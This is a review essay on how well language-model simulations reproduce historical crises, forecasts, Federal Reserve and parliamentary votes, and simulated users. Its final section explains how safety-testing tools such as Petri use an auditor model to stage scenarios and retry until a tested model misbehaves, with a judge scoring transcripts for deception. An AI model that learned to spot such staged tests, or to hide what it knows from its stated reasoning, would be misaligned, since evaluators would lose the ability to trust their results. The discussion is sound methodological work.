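Hua and colleagues also changed the circumstances, running each version only a few times. Without a triggering event, the countries armed themselves but did not fight in any of three runs. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one of three runs, and a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia did so in two of three. But cutting Germany's forces to a third, or tripling France's, made no clear difference to either country's decisions about war. Nobody can check these responses against history, but a planner should still be wary of simulated governments that ignore such a large change in the balance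 of forces.

The general instructions had a much stronger effect. Countries declared war in the first round when Hua and colleagues encouraged aggression, but none did in ten rounds when the instructions urged caution. The 1914 result therefore depends partly on the default wording, which is somewhere between the two.

Even with a correct answer list, these cases would be weak evidence because they are famous. An assassination that sets two alliances of great powers against each other is easy to recognise even when the names are changed. Hua and colleagues argue that their models reasoned from the profiles instead of remembering. When they restored the real names and told the models to replicate history, all three models scored 97 percent on alliances and varied little between runs, much less than in the disguised version. This suggests that the models were not reciting history in the disguised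 version, but they could still have partly drawn on it.

In another check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the war never happened, and it still produced a world war. But GPT-3.5's simulated wars had made little sense even before this training, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model was relying on its memory of the real war.

### Telling a model to forget

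A model can benefit from temporal leakage even if it never read about the exact decision in the test. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that events shape everything written after them, so an outcome leaves traces in text on other subjects. For example, a general's memoirs may reveal which side won a dispute that they never discuss.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, using nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both have successors now. Some questions were settled before any of the models finished training, and the rest after all of them had. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if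 the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of this gap. It closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of political events harder for the models to suppress.

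The later questions might also have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues used questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of one DeepSeek model but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two performed about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. Difficulty alone cannot explain the gap, because both models answered the same questions.

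Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal leakage. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, 98.8 percent of the answers from models trained to reason at length did not mention later events. Yet these models had a larger gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given an event a 40 percent chance, and it happened. The Brier score, which is the squared error, would be 0.36 (0.6²). If a faint memory raises the forecast to 70 percent, halfway to certainty, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09 (0.3²). Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage implies that leakage helps most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, as is often true of famous crises.

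Some researchers try to enforce the date more strictly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's reasons into separate claims and accepts only those it can verify as coming from before the date. *TEMPO* (2026) trains the model to respect the date, and reports that leakage fell from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent. These methods are better than an instruction alone, but Li's results suggest that knowledge can influence a decision without appearing in the reasons given for it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) adds that such a test is meaningful only if the model knows the outcome. Researchers should therefore ask the model directly about the outcome before concluding that it held back what it knew.

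### Leaks in the briefing

Knowledge of later events can leak in through retrieved documents as well as through the model itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan", limited the results to before December 2018, and found that the city's virology institute featured prominently. The institute became famous only after the pandemic began, so the search engine was probably ranking old pages using later information. *TEMPO* likewise found that giving models a search tool with a strict date filter often made leakage worse.

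Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question must already be settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a model given a detailed briefing on an obscure border dispute may infer that something important happened there, since researchers seldom reconstruct disputes that came to nothing.

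In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had AI agents run a simulated technology firm through nine periods from 1990 to 2040 and scored the first six against history. In each period, the agents read a dated briefing and chose what to build. A judge then revealed what had really happened and passed on lessons for the next period. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the firm once and Luna 6 ran it three times. The firm did not represent a real company, so the study tests the method of scoring against history, not whether an AI can imitate a particular actor.

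The firm's scores rose over time in all four runs, as they should if it was learning from the lessons. But the judge also found more hindsight in higher-scoring periods (the correlation between the total score and the mark for avoiding hindsight was −0.58). Ghosh concludes that the historical periods cannot show whether the firm was learning or the model was remembering.

The briefings may have contributed. One for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for linking documents at the physics laboratory CERN, and that proposal later became the World Wide Web. It was already public, but someone writing in 1990 would have had little reason to single it out. WarAgent's country profiles have the same weakness, because the people who wrote them knew which facts about 1914 would matter.

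Punishing hindsight also rewarded caution. The firm with the best average score over the historical periods ran cautious trials for fifty years and never released a product. It scored well on avoiding hindsight partly because it committed to so little. An AI-played leader scored this way could do well by being vague. The evidence is limited, because the same model played the firm and judged it in every run, and in the later runs it had probably seen records of the first. Ghosh proposes adding periods with an invented history to see how often the judge finds hindsight where none is possible.

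### When a disguise lowers accuracy from 90 to 55 percent

Suppose a model plays the leaders in 40 past crises, with four options in each, and picks the option the real leader chose 36 times (90 percent). Researchers then replace the names, places and dates, and the model picks the real leader's choice 22 times (55 percent).

The 35-point fall shows that the identifying details mattered, but not why. Removing them may have stopped the model from matching each crisis to an outcome in its training data. It may also have removed legitimate information, such as a leader's well-known dislike of risk. One way to separate these explanations is to disguise another 40 crises that happened after the model's training ended, since their outcomes can't be in the training data.

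| | Real names | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises before the end of training | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Crises after the end of training | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The disguise lowers the score by 10 points even where memory cannot help, so memory probably accounts for about 25 of the 35 points. This assumes that names provide as much legitimate information in the older crises as in the newer ones. If the older leaders are better known, memory accounts for fewer than 25 points.

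The remaining 55 percent accuracy may still partly reflect memory. Suppose the model can name 10 of the 40 disguised crises when asked, and chose correctly in 9 of them. That leaves 13 correct out of the other 30, or 43 percent. Random choice would be right in 25 percent of cases, so the model may have some skill, but it may also have partly recognised crises that it could not name.

Removing names can improve a model's performance. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a study by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding company names in headlines improved GPT's stock trading over a period covered by its training. The names had apparently distracted the model more than they had helped it remember. If disguising cases leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, the model may still have remembered them, because the loss from weaker recall and the gain from less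 distraction could cancel out.

Altering the facts makes a case harder to recognise, but it may also change the right answer. If researchers halve the size of an army, nobody knows whether the real leader would still have attacked.

### New events and old text

Using only events from after the model's training ended avoids most of these problems, but the stated cutoff is not always reliable. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its knowledge ran to November. It then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The model could have guessed this from earlier press discussion of a visit, but leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff is still a sensible precaution. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, provided that nobody updates the model or adds newer information to its instructions.

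Few suitable crises happen in any one year, and the newest models have the fewest that took place after their training data ends. With recent crises, it is also harder to give the model only what the leader knew, because the documents that would show this are usually still secret. The archives may be open for older crises, but the model has probably read about the outcome.

Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before the crisis. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes several such projects, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A model with a 1913 cutoff could play a government in July 1914 without having read about the war. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat larger model on English text and wrote a test of 2,344 events to check its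 competence and whether its knowledge stops at its cutoff. Talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, so it could play leaders in the crises of the 1930s.

These models are small and know much less than the ones now used in wargames, so a poor result might reflect weak reasoning more than missing hindsight. Their training texts are also an uneven record of the past. Talkie, for example, learned from English-language books, newspapers and other publications, which are a poor guide to what German or Japanese ministers told one another in private. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. Modern influence could still enter later, because the developers used a language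 model as a judge when they trained Talkie to follow instructions, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

Period models may be more useful as a comparison than as players. Talkie's developers also trained a twin on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computing. If the twin reproduced the decisions of the 1930s much better than Talkie did, a likely reason would be that it had memorized them, though modern text also differs from period text in other ways.

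Arunkumar and colleagues show why such a comparison is better than one with chance. They gave models a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2 percent. For some models, most of the answers could not have been in the training data, yet one of them ranked a strong quarter above a weak one up to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It had probably learned general associations between dates and economic conditions. A model could likewise associate a certain decade with violence without having memorized any particular war.

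### Greenland and the crisis data

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026) compares a simulated dispute, in which the United States presses Denmark to give up Greenland, with a large collection of past disputes. It used eight models that were recent at the time, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2. In each game, six models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing from eight actions such as a direct offer, economic pressure, a military show of force and a concession. The study reports 3,604 completed games.

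In the English-language games, the players chose escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time under the basic briefing. Presenting an American takeover as a real possibility raised the rate to 28.6 percent, while stressing international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future left it almost unchanged at 10.9 percent. When simulated leaders are tested on a past crisis, the researcher who writes the briefing could therefore push them toward or away from the historical decision.

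Many of the 3,604 games did not involve language models. The archive holds 3,615 files because it includes some reruns. The study classifies 2,185 files as real model play, 1,160 as the output of a stand-in program and 270 as uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games are classified as real model play, so the study bases its main conclusions on the 2,572 English games, although 387 of those are also stand-in or uncertain.

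This undermines one of the study's most striking findings, that only three of the eight models can gain concessions without coercion. The United States did so in 58 games, but 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese. The study calls its language comparison exploratory for this reason, yet still presents the peaceful outcomes as a difference between models.

To compare the models with real governments, the study uses the International Crisis Behavior data, which record crises that states have faced since the end of the First World War, including what triggered each one and how the state responded. It matches its eight actions to categories in the data and limits the comparison to territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. It describes the comparison but gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how closely the models matched the governments.

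A close match would also have been hard to interpret. As in the survey-ship example, the overall frequencies could match even if the models chose force in different circumstances from the real leaders, and pressure within an alliance may not resemble a confrontation between rivals. The data would be more useful for picking cases, because researchers could draw crises at random instead of choosing only famous ones. They would need another source for disputes that never became crises.

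### What one outcome can show

In WarAgent, the simulated Britain went to war with Germany in one of seven runs with GPT-4. The real Britain did go to war, but this mismatch doesn't establish that the simulation failed. One war in seven runs is consistent with the model choosing war anywhere from less than 1 percent to 58 percent of the time. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not show how likely the real Britain was to enter the war in 1914.

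One outcome can still help choose between two players, but usually only a little. If one gave war a 60 percent chance and the other 30 percent, and war followed, the evidence favours the first by two to one. If the first player's odds were correct and every crisis looked like this one, it would take about 16 crises on average for the evidence to reach 20 to one. A single outcome is stronger evidence when it contradicts a player that was nearly certain. If a leader does something that one player gave a 1 percent chance and another gave a 50 percent chance, the evidence favours the second by 50 to one.

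Scoring many decisions from the same crisis adds less evidence than it seems to, because one lucky assumption can make many answers right. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win a close presidential election and answers every related question accordingly. The forecaster will look brilliant half the time. A player that assumes a great war is coming in 1914 may likewise get the mobilisations, alliances and declarations of war right from that assumption alone. Twenty such decisions can amount to little more than one test, so it is better to score a few decisions from each of many unrelated crises.

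### Did human wargames predict real events?

Supporters of wargaming often point to games that seemed to predict real events. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. In the Pentagon's 1964 Sigma games, bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in, as it also failed to do in the war.

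The familiar stories about interwar and Cold War games don't show how accurately such games predict events. If officers play a hundred different games and each has a 3 percent chance of including a particular event, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one game will include it. Measuring accuracy would require a record of every game, including those that were wrong, with forecasts written down beforehand and a simple rule for comparing them with what happened, and these stories come without such a record.

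Comparing a simulation with a simple rule matters as much as the full list. No player used nuclear weapons in RAND's political games of the 1950s, and no government has used one since, but a rule that always predicts no nuclear use has been just as accurate.

Outside the military, Green and Armstrong counted the misses as well as the successes when they scored role-plays. Military games are harder to score this way, partly because planners act on the results. If a game shows an attack succeeding, the defender may strengthen its position and deter the attack. The game's forecast will then look wrong.

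## Can AI agents reproduce the recorded votes of institutions?

AI agents are easier to test against committees, parliaments and courts than against presidents. These institutions decide the same kinds of question repeatedly under written rules, and many publish how each member voted. The UN General Assembly has an especially large record. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) counts 5,555 resolutions since 1946 on which countries did not all vote the same way, with 841,403 individual votes. New votes keep arriving after a model's training ends, which helps researchers avoid temporal leakage.

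### Base rates and skill scores

Most institutions approve most of the proposals they vote on, partly because sponsors tend to withdraw those that would fail. High accuracy can therefore be worthless. Suppose a council approves 92 of 100 proposals and a simulator predicts 90 of the 100 outcomes correctly. Predicting approval every time would have been right 92 times. A skill score measures the simulator against a simple rule like this one:

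skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the rule) / (1 − accuracy of the rule)

Here the skill is (0.90 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or −0.25. The formula works like the earlier correction for chance, but its baseline is a rule someone might use in practice rather than random choice, so a negative score means the rule does better.

A simulator with negative skill can still be useful. Both simulators in this invented example are right 90 times, but one is much better at identifying rejections.

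| | Rejections predicted (of 8) | False alarms (of 92) | Skill | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Simulator A | 6 | 8 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Simulator B | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 60% |

When Simulator A predicts a rejection, it is right 6 times out of 14, or 43 percent, while 8 percent of all proposals are rejected. That would help a diplomat who wants to know which proposals are at risk of rejection. Balanced accuracy shows the difference because it averages the shares of approvals and rejections predicted correctly, however rare rejections are.

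### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has twelve voting members and normally meets eight times a year. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate all 218 of its meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The model is now several generations old, but its early training cutoff leaves more recent meetings to test it on. Each of twelve agents received a member's biography, the economic data available at the time, and the rate and statement from the previous meeting. The agents formed opinions, discussed them and voted on the chair's proposal.

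The simulation correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold its rate at 91 percent of meetings (198). Always predicting a hold would have been right at 66 percent (144), which gives the simulation a skill score of 0.73 relative to that baseline.

Most of those meetings took place before GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023. When asked directly, the model correctly stated the decision for 97.2 percent of the 218 meetings. It would get exactly that score if it recalled all 196 earlier decisions and guessed "no change" for the 22 later ones. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory, because its average error was about the same before and after the cutoff. But a comparison with a rule that never changes the rate shows that the later meetings were easier to predict. The errors are in hundredths of a percentage point, and the rule's errors are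 calculated from the Fed's actual rate changes.

| | Simulation's average error | No-change rule's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 196 meetings before the cutoff | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| 22 meetings after the cutoff | 9.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation clearly beat the no-change rule before the cutoff and did slightly worse than it afterward. This does not prove that memory helped, because the Fed also moved less in the later period, which favors a no-change rule. Still, the comparison shows that similar errors before and after the cutoff are not evidence of similar skill.

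The results for direction are also weaker in recent years. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that the simulation was right for 18 of 23 meetings (78.3 percent) in the period from September 2023. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* notes that the Fed cut its rate three times in 2024 and three times in 2025. It held the rate at the other 17 meetings, so the simulation was right only once more than a forecast that always predicted a hold, which gives it a skill of 0.17. Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision would have been right 18 times, as often as the simulation.

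Kazinnik and Sinclair have also begun recording forecasts in advance. In April 2026, an earlier version of their program predicted an interest rate cut that month and an increase in June, and the Fed held rates both times. The corrected program gets both right, but only in hindsight. Its July forecast, recorded before the meeting, implied a hold, and the Fed held.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o with only three agents for the members, each representing a type such as the "Regional Pragmatist". The best version predicted the exact rate change at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024, and the direction at all 16. Always predicting a hold would have been right 9 times, and repeating the last direction 12 times. But six of the meetings came before the model's training cutoff, and the agents saw the odds that financial markets gave to each outcome. A fairer comparison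 would be a rule that picks the outcome markets consider most likely, but Hou and colleagues did not score one. For example, markets put the chance of an increase at about one in three before the July 2026 meeting (Federal Reserve, 2026, minutes), so this rule would have correctly predicted a hold.

### Parliaments and the Security Council

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had language models vote as 710 members of the parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. Each persona prompt included the member's name, age, country, national party and European political group. The models also received the group representatives' speeches on each proposal, with names and parties removed. The main model was Llama 3, which is now old and has a stated training cutoff before the first vote.

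Members voted in favour 77 percent of the time, against 17 percent of the time and abstained 6 percent of the time. Kreutner and colleagues scored their predictions with weighted F1, which counts both missed votes and false alarms for each type of vote. Their best version scored 0.793, while predicting "in favour" every time would score 0.666. This gives a skill of 0.38, meaning the best version closed 38 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

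This is real skill, but much of it may come from information about each member's party. A smaller version of Llama 3 scored 0.722 when given only the member's name and national party, against 0.728 with the full description. Comparing the models with a rule that members vote as their party usually does on similar proposals would therefore be a harder test than comparing them with a rule that members always vote in favour. Some simulated members' positions also seemed easy to change. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with invented ones arguing the opposite, simulated members from the far left and far right changed their votes much more often than those from the centre.

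*Political Actor Agent* (2024) describes a simulation of the US Congress with Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini. Each simulated legislator was given 20 of the real legislator's past votes, and the simulation was tested on later votes. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) reports its accuracy as 91.8 percent. Whether that is good depends on how many of the votes were one-sided and how often legislators followed their party. Testing on later votes keeps the answers out of the prompt, but they may still be in the model's training data.

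Votes are most one-sided in the UN Security Council. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), Liang, Yang and colleagues collected 17,430 votes by its members between 1994 and 2024, and 97.6 percent were in favour. They gave models the text of a draft resolution and told them to vote as a particular country. GPT-4o did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.823. Always voting in favour would score 0.333, because balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each of the three possible votes. GPT-4o could have read about most of these votes in training.

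Only 16 of the 17,430 votes were "against". Liang and colleagues reserved half of the rarer votes for testing, so about eight "against" votes determine a third of the score, and each one moves it by about four percentage points. An "against" vote from any of the five permanent members is a veto, so the benchmark barely tests whether a model can predict the votes that matter most.

### Dissents, vetoes and changes of course

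Nearly any method can predict a routine approval, so rare votes are the best way to tell a good simulator from a simple rule. A study should report how many of the actual vetoes, dissents and policy changes the simulator predicted, and how many it predicted that did not happen. It should also score each member by name. Suppose three of a committee's twelve members dissent, and a simulation predicts three dissents, all by other members. The simulation has the right number of dissents but is wrong about six members, while a rule that nobody ever dissents is wrong about only three.

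The Fed shows why it matters to check which members dissent as well as how many. Kazinnik and Sinclair set their simulation's threshold for dissent so that the overall rate would match the historical 4 to 8 percent of votes, so a match is not evidence that the agents dissent as members do. The historical rate has also become a poor guide. In April 2026, four members dissented at one meeting for the first time since 1992, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fed holds rates steady* (2026). There were three more dissents in July and two in October.

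In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation for 2026, the agents playing Neel Kashkari and Lisa Cook favoured lower rates. The real Kashkari voted for an increase in July, along with Beth Hammack and Lorie Logan (Federal Reserve, 2026). Cook did the same in October, in her first dissent (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). The simulation correctly placed Hammack and Logan among those who favoured higher rates. It started from March data, and inflation later rose, which could explain part of the error about Kashkari and Cook. But the simulated Kashkari and Cook also dissented in favour of lower rates when Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated an oil shock that raised inflation.

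A record of votes can omit the reason for a dissent. In April, Hammack, Kashkari and Logan agreed with holding the rate but objected to wording that hinted at future cuts. A simulator that only chooses a rate cannot represent that disagreement, and one that predicted they would vote for an increase would get credit for three dissents despite getting the reason wrong.

Changes in policy also need a separate score. In September 2024 the Fed cut its rate by half a point after more than a year without a change. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that their simulation made a quarter-point cut, but their table gives a predicted rate of 5.33 percent, down from 5.375. That counts as a hold under their own definition, so the simulation missed the change.

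A program can predict most of a judge's votes without reproducing any legal reasoning, so accurate predictions alone don't show that it reasons like the judge. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) describes an algorithm that predicts a justice's vote from the other justices' votes and the court's voting record, with no information about the law or the case. It was right 83 percent of the time, according to *DRAssist* (2025). The algorithm can't forecast a decision, because it needs to know how the other justices voted.

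### Do the agents deliberate as members do?

Members of real institutions bargain, defer to colleagues and support one proposal in return for help with another. Most simulations test for none of this. *Digital Pantheon* points out that *Political Actor Agent* predicts individual votes but not the bargaining that forms coalitions. It also criticizes the evaluation of POLCA, a simulation of coalition talks, which compared the final agreements with real ones but did not track which party had won which clause.

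Kreutner and colleagues suggest that their models almost never abstained because they lacked the incentives real members have. Most real abstentions came from opposition groups, which can abstain more freely because they do not have to hold a majority together. A member whose national party and European group disagree may also abstain to avoid offending either, since the national party controls the member's place on the ballot and the European group can advance the member's career. The simulated members had no careers to protect, and they also voted with their parties slightly more consistently than the real ones did.

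Agents that talk to one another tend to agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. All members ended with the same answer in 51 percent of the human groups, 85 percent of the chat-model groups and 96 percent of the reasoning-model groups. The people had no constituents or long-term rivals, so a parliament might differ from the agents even more. A central bank that values consensus might differ less.

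Researchers could check the process directly at the Fed, which publishes members' prepared statements after five years. They could compare the opinions simulated and real members held before a meeting, and see who gave way. The best cases would be meetings whose records came out after the model's training ended.

### One model or many agents

The simplest design uses one model to predict what the whole institution will do. The Arctic wargame did this by giving a single model weights for Russia's ministries and intelligence services. Separate agents can reproduce individual votes and apply the institution's rules, but they cost more to run, and their discussion does not necessarily improve the forecast.

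Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this by combining the same twelve opinions with a formula instead of a discussion. The formula predicted the direction correctly at 93 percent of meetings, against 91 percent for the discussion, and had a slightly smaller average error. Removing parts of the discussion raised the number of dissents by about 40 percent without affecting accuracy, so the discussion increased agreement among the agents without improving their forecasts. Both versions used twelve separate personas, so the experiment does not show how well one model playing the whole committee would have done.

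Twelve agents that run on the same model are also less independent than twelve people. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority view after a discussion among agents usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. But in 19 percent of the cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, the group reached the wrong judgement because facts had dropped out of the conversation.

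A fair comparison would give a single model the same information as the agents and score both on the same new decisions. Liang and colleagues came close, because they also asked models to predict whether the Security Council would adopt each draft. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.677, lower than its 0.823 on the votes of individual countries, but the two tasks used different sets of drafts. A direct test would apply the council's rule (at least nine votes in favour and no veto) to the fifteen simulated votes on a draft and compare the result with the single prediction.

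Each member needs a separate agent if the question is about the members themselves. In one of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments, replacing four of the twelve members with people who had favoured higher or lower rates in the past changed the year-end rate by up to 1.68 percentage points. A single model playing "the Fed" could not show which appointments caused such a change. Nobody can check the figure against history, though, because the real committee never faced the same economy with two different memberships.

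### From routine votes to crises

If 95 of an institution's 100 decisions are routine and the other five are made in crises, a simulator that gets every routine decision right and every crisis decision wrong is still 95 percent accurate. Success on routine votes shows that a model has learned the members' usual positions and the institution's habits, but a crisis may disrupt both.

The Fed simulation made its largest errors in such periods. At an emergency meeting in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed cut its rate by a full percentage point. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that the simulation "cut deeply", but their figures imply a cut of about a third of a point. In 2022, when inflation was high, the Fed raised its rate by three quarters of a point four times in a row, while the simulated increases were between 0.23 and 0.38 points. All five predictions count as correct in the 91 percent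 figure because their direction was right. An AI-played government with the same fault would respond to an attack in the right direction but far too weakly.

Kazinnik and Sinclair nevertheless use what they call the "validated" committee to study political pressure. In their simulation, a president secretly gets the chair to propose a cut of one percentage point. In most versions, at least eight of the eleven other members vote against the proposal, and the rate stays about where it would have been. If the president makes the demand publicly, the rate moves about a tenth of the way toward the level the president wants. A good record on ordinary rate decisions does not test these predictions. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite only one well-documented case of a president directly pressing a Fed chair, Richard Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. The committee did lower rates,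 but historians still cannot tell whether Burns was coerced or convinced.

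## Do the simulated people and attackers in AI safety tests behave like real ones?

Developers and governments also use simulated people to test AI models for safety. One language model plays a customer, an employer, an attacker or someone the tested model tries to persuade, and researchers watch how the tested model behaves. Such tests also include wargames that put a model in charge of a country to see whether it escalates. Researchers use the simulated person only to learn about the tested model, but a poor imitation can make that model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

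### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes a process with these steps:

1. Researchers write seed instructions, which describe a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model sets the scene. It writes the tested model's standing instructions, invents tools for it and plays the people it meets. If the tested model opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents.
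3. The auditor continues according to what the tested model does. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the tested model's reply.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.
5. Researchers look at the most interesting transcripts and revise the scenarios.

Even the first step may not need a person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor.

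In Petri, the auditor can take back a message and try another until the model misbehaves, which a real employer can't do. This helps to find failures, but it also makes the failure rate depend on how persistently the auditor looks. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor can do this by default, while a filter for unrealistic messages is off by default.

### Simulated customers and human ones

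The best comparisons of simulated and real people come from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent changes flights and handles returns for a customer simulated by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 and the simulators included GPT-5.1. Both models now have successors.

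The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than it did with people. The simulated customers were more polite (49 percent of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, against 15 percent of people's) and tended to give all the details at once, while people sent many more short messages. When something went wrong, people complained, but simulated customers often tried another approach. With simulated customers, the agent therefore had less need to ask questions or deal with annoyance.

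Three separate groups of people did the tasks, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues could also measure a noise ceiling, which is how closely people match other people. On their 100-point index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, telling GPT-5 Mini how simulated users differ from human ones made it more humanlike in some ways but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

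The automatic scoring was also questionable. People thought the agent had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33 percent of the conversations that τ-bench counted as successes, and that it had succeeded in 71 percent of those τ-bench counted as failures. The participants were themselves standing in for real customers and acting out instructions. A customer who had really lost money might have been less patient.

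An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with simulated customers to tasks it always completed. The average success rate in simulation was therefore 50 percent, and the rate with American participants was close to it, at 45.2 percent. But when the two rates were compared at each level, they differed by an average of about 15 points. With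 people, the agent completed 31 percent of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39 percent of those it had completed 60 percent of the time.

Some of that difference is probably an artefact. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task only five times to set its level, so some tasks must have landed in the bottom level by bad luck and would have had better results on any second attempt.

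The causes of failure also differed. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49 percent and the customer alone in 40 percent. In 45 failed conversations with people, the figures were 24 and 62 percent. Developers who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's errors and neglect how it handles people who misunderstand or forget something. They would also miss that the agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with those of Standard American English (39 against 51 percent).

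### Does the better model still win?

Unrealistic simulated customers can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose Agent A asks careful questions and completes 75 percent of tasks with any customer, while Agent B completes 85 percent when the customer gives every detail at the start and 45 percent otherwise. If 90 percent of simulated customers give every detail, Agent B scores 81 percent in the test and ranks above Agent A. But if only 40 percent of real customers do so, Agent B would complete just 61 percent of their tasks, fewer than Agent A.

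Neither customer-service study can show whether this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the full comparison in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the measures that researchers use to judge simulators. They had a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, play people working with an agent on tasks such as web apps and documents. They then damaged the simulation in ten ways, such as by making the simulated user forget requirements, approve broken work or favour one agent. Of three existing sets of measures, two detected six of the ten faults and the other detected five. All three missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. On the measures'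 combined scores, simulated users who approved broken work even did better than undamaged ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed them in response to the gaps they found. Even so, when up to half of the simulated users approved broken work, the measures of group behaviour could not distinguish damaged groups from undamaged ones better than chance.

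They also compared six simulators using 351 sessions with real users. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier project that compared how real and simulated users rate AI assistants, produced the ranking of agents closest to the one based on real users' reactions. A different simulator was the most faithful to the users themselves, so the most lifelike simulator won't necessarily give the most accurate ranking. This result depends partly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

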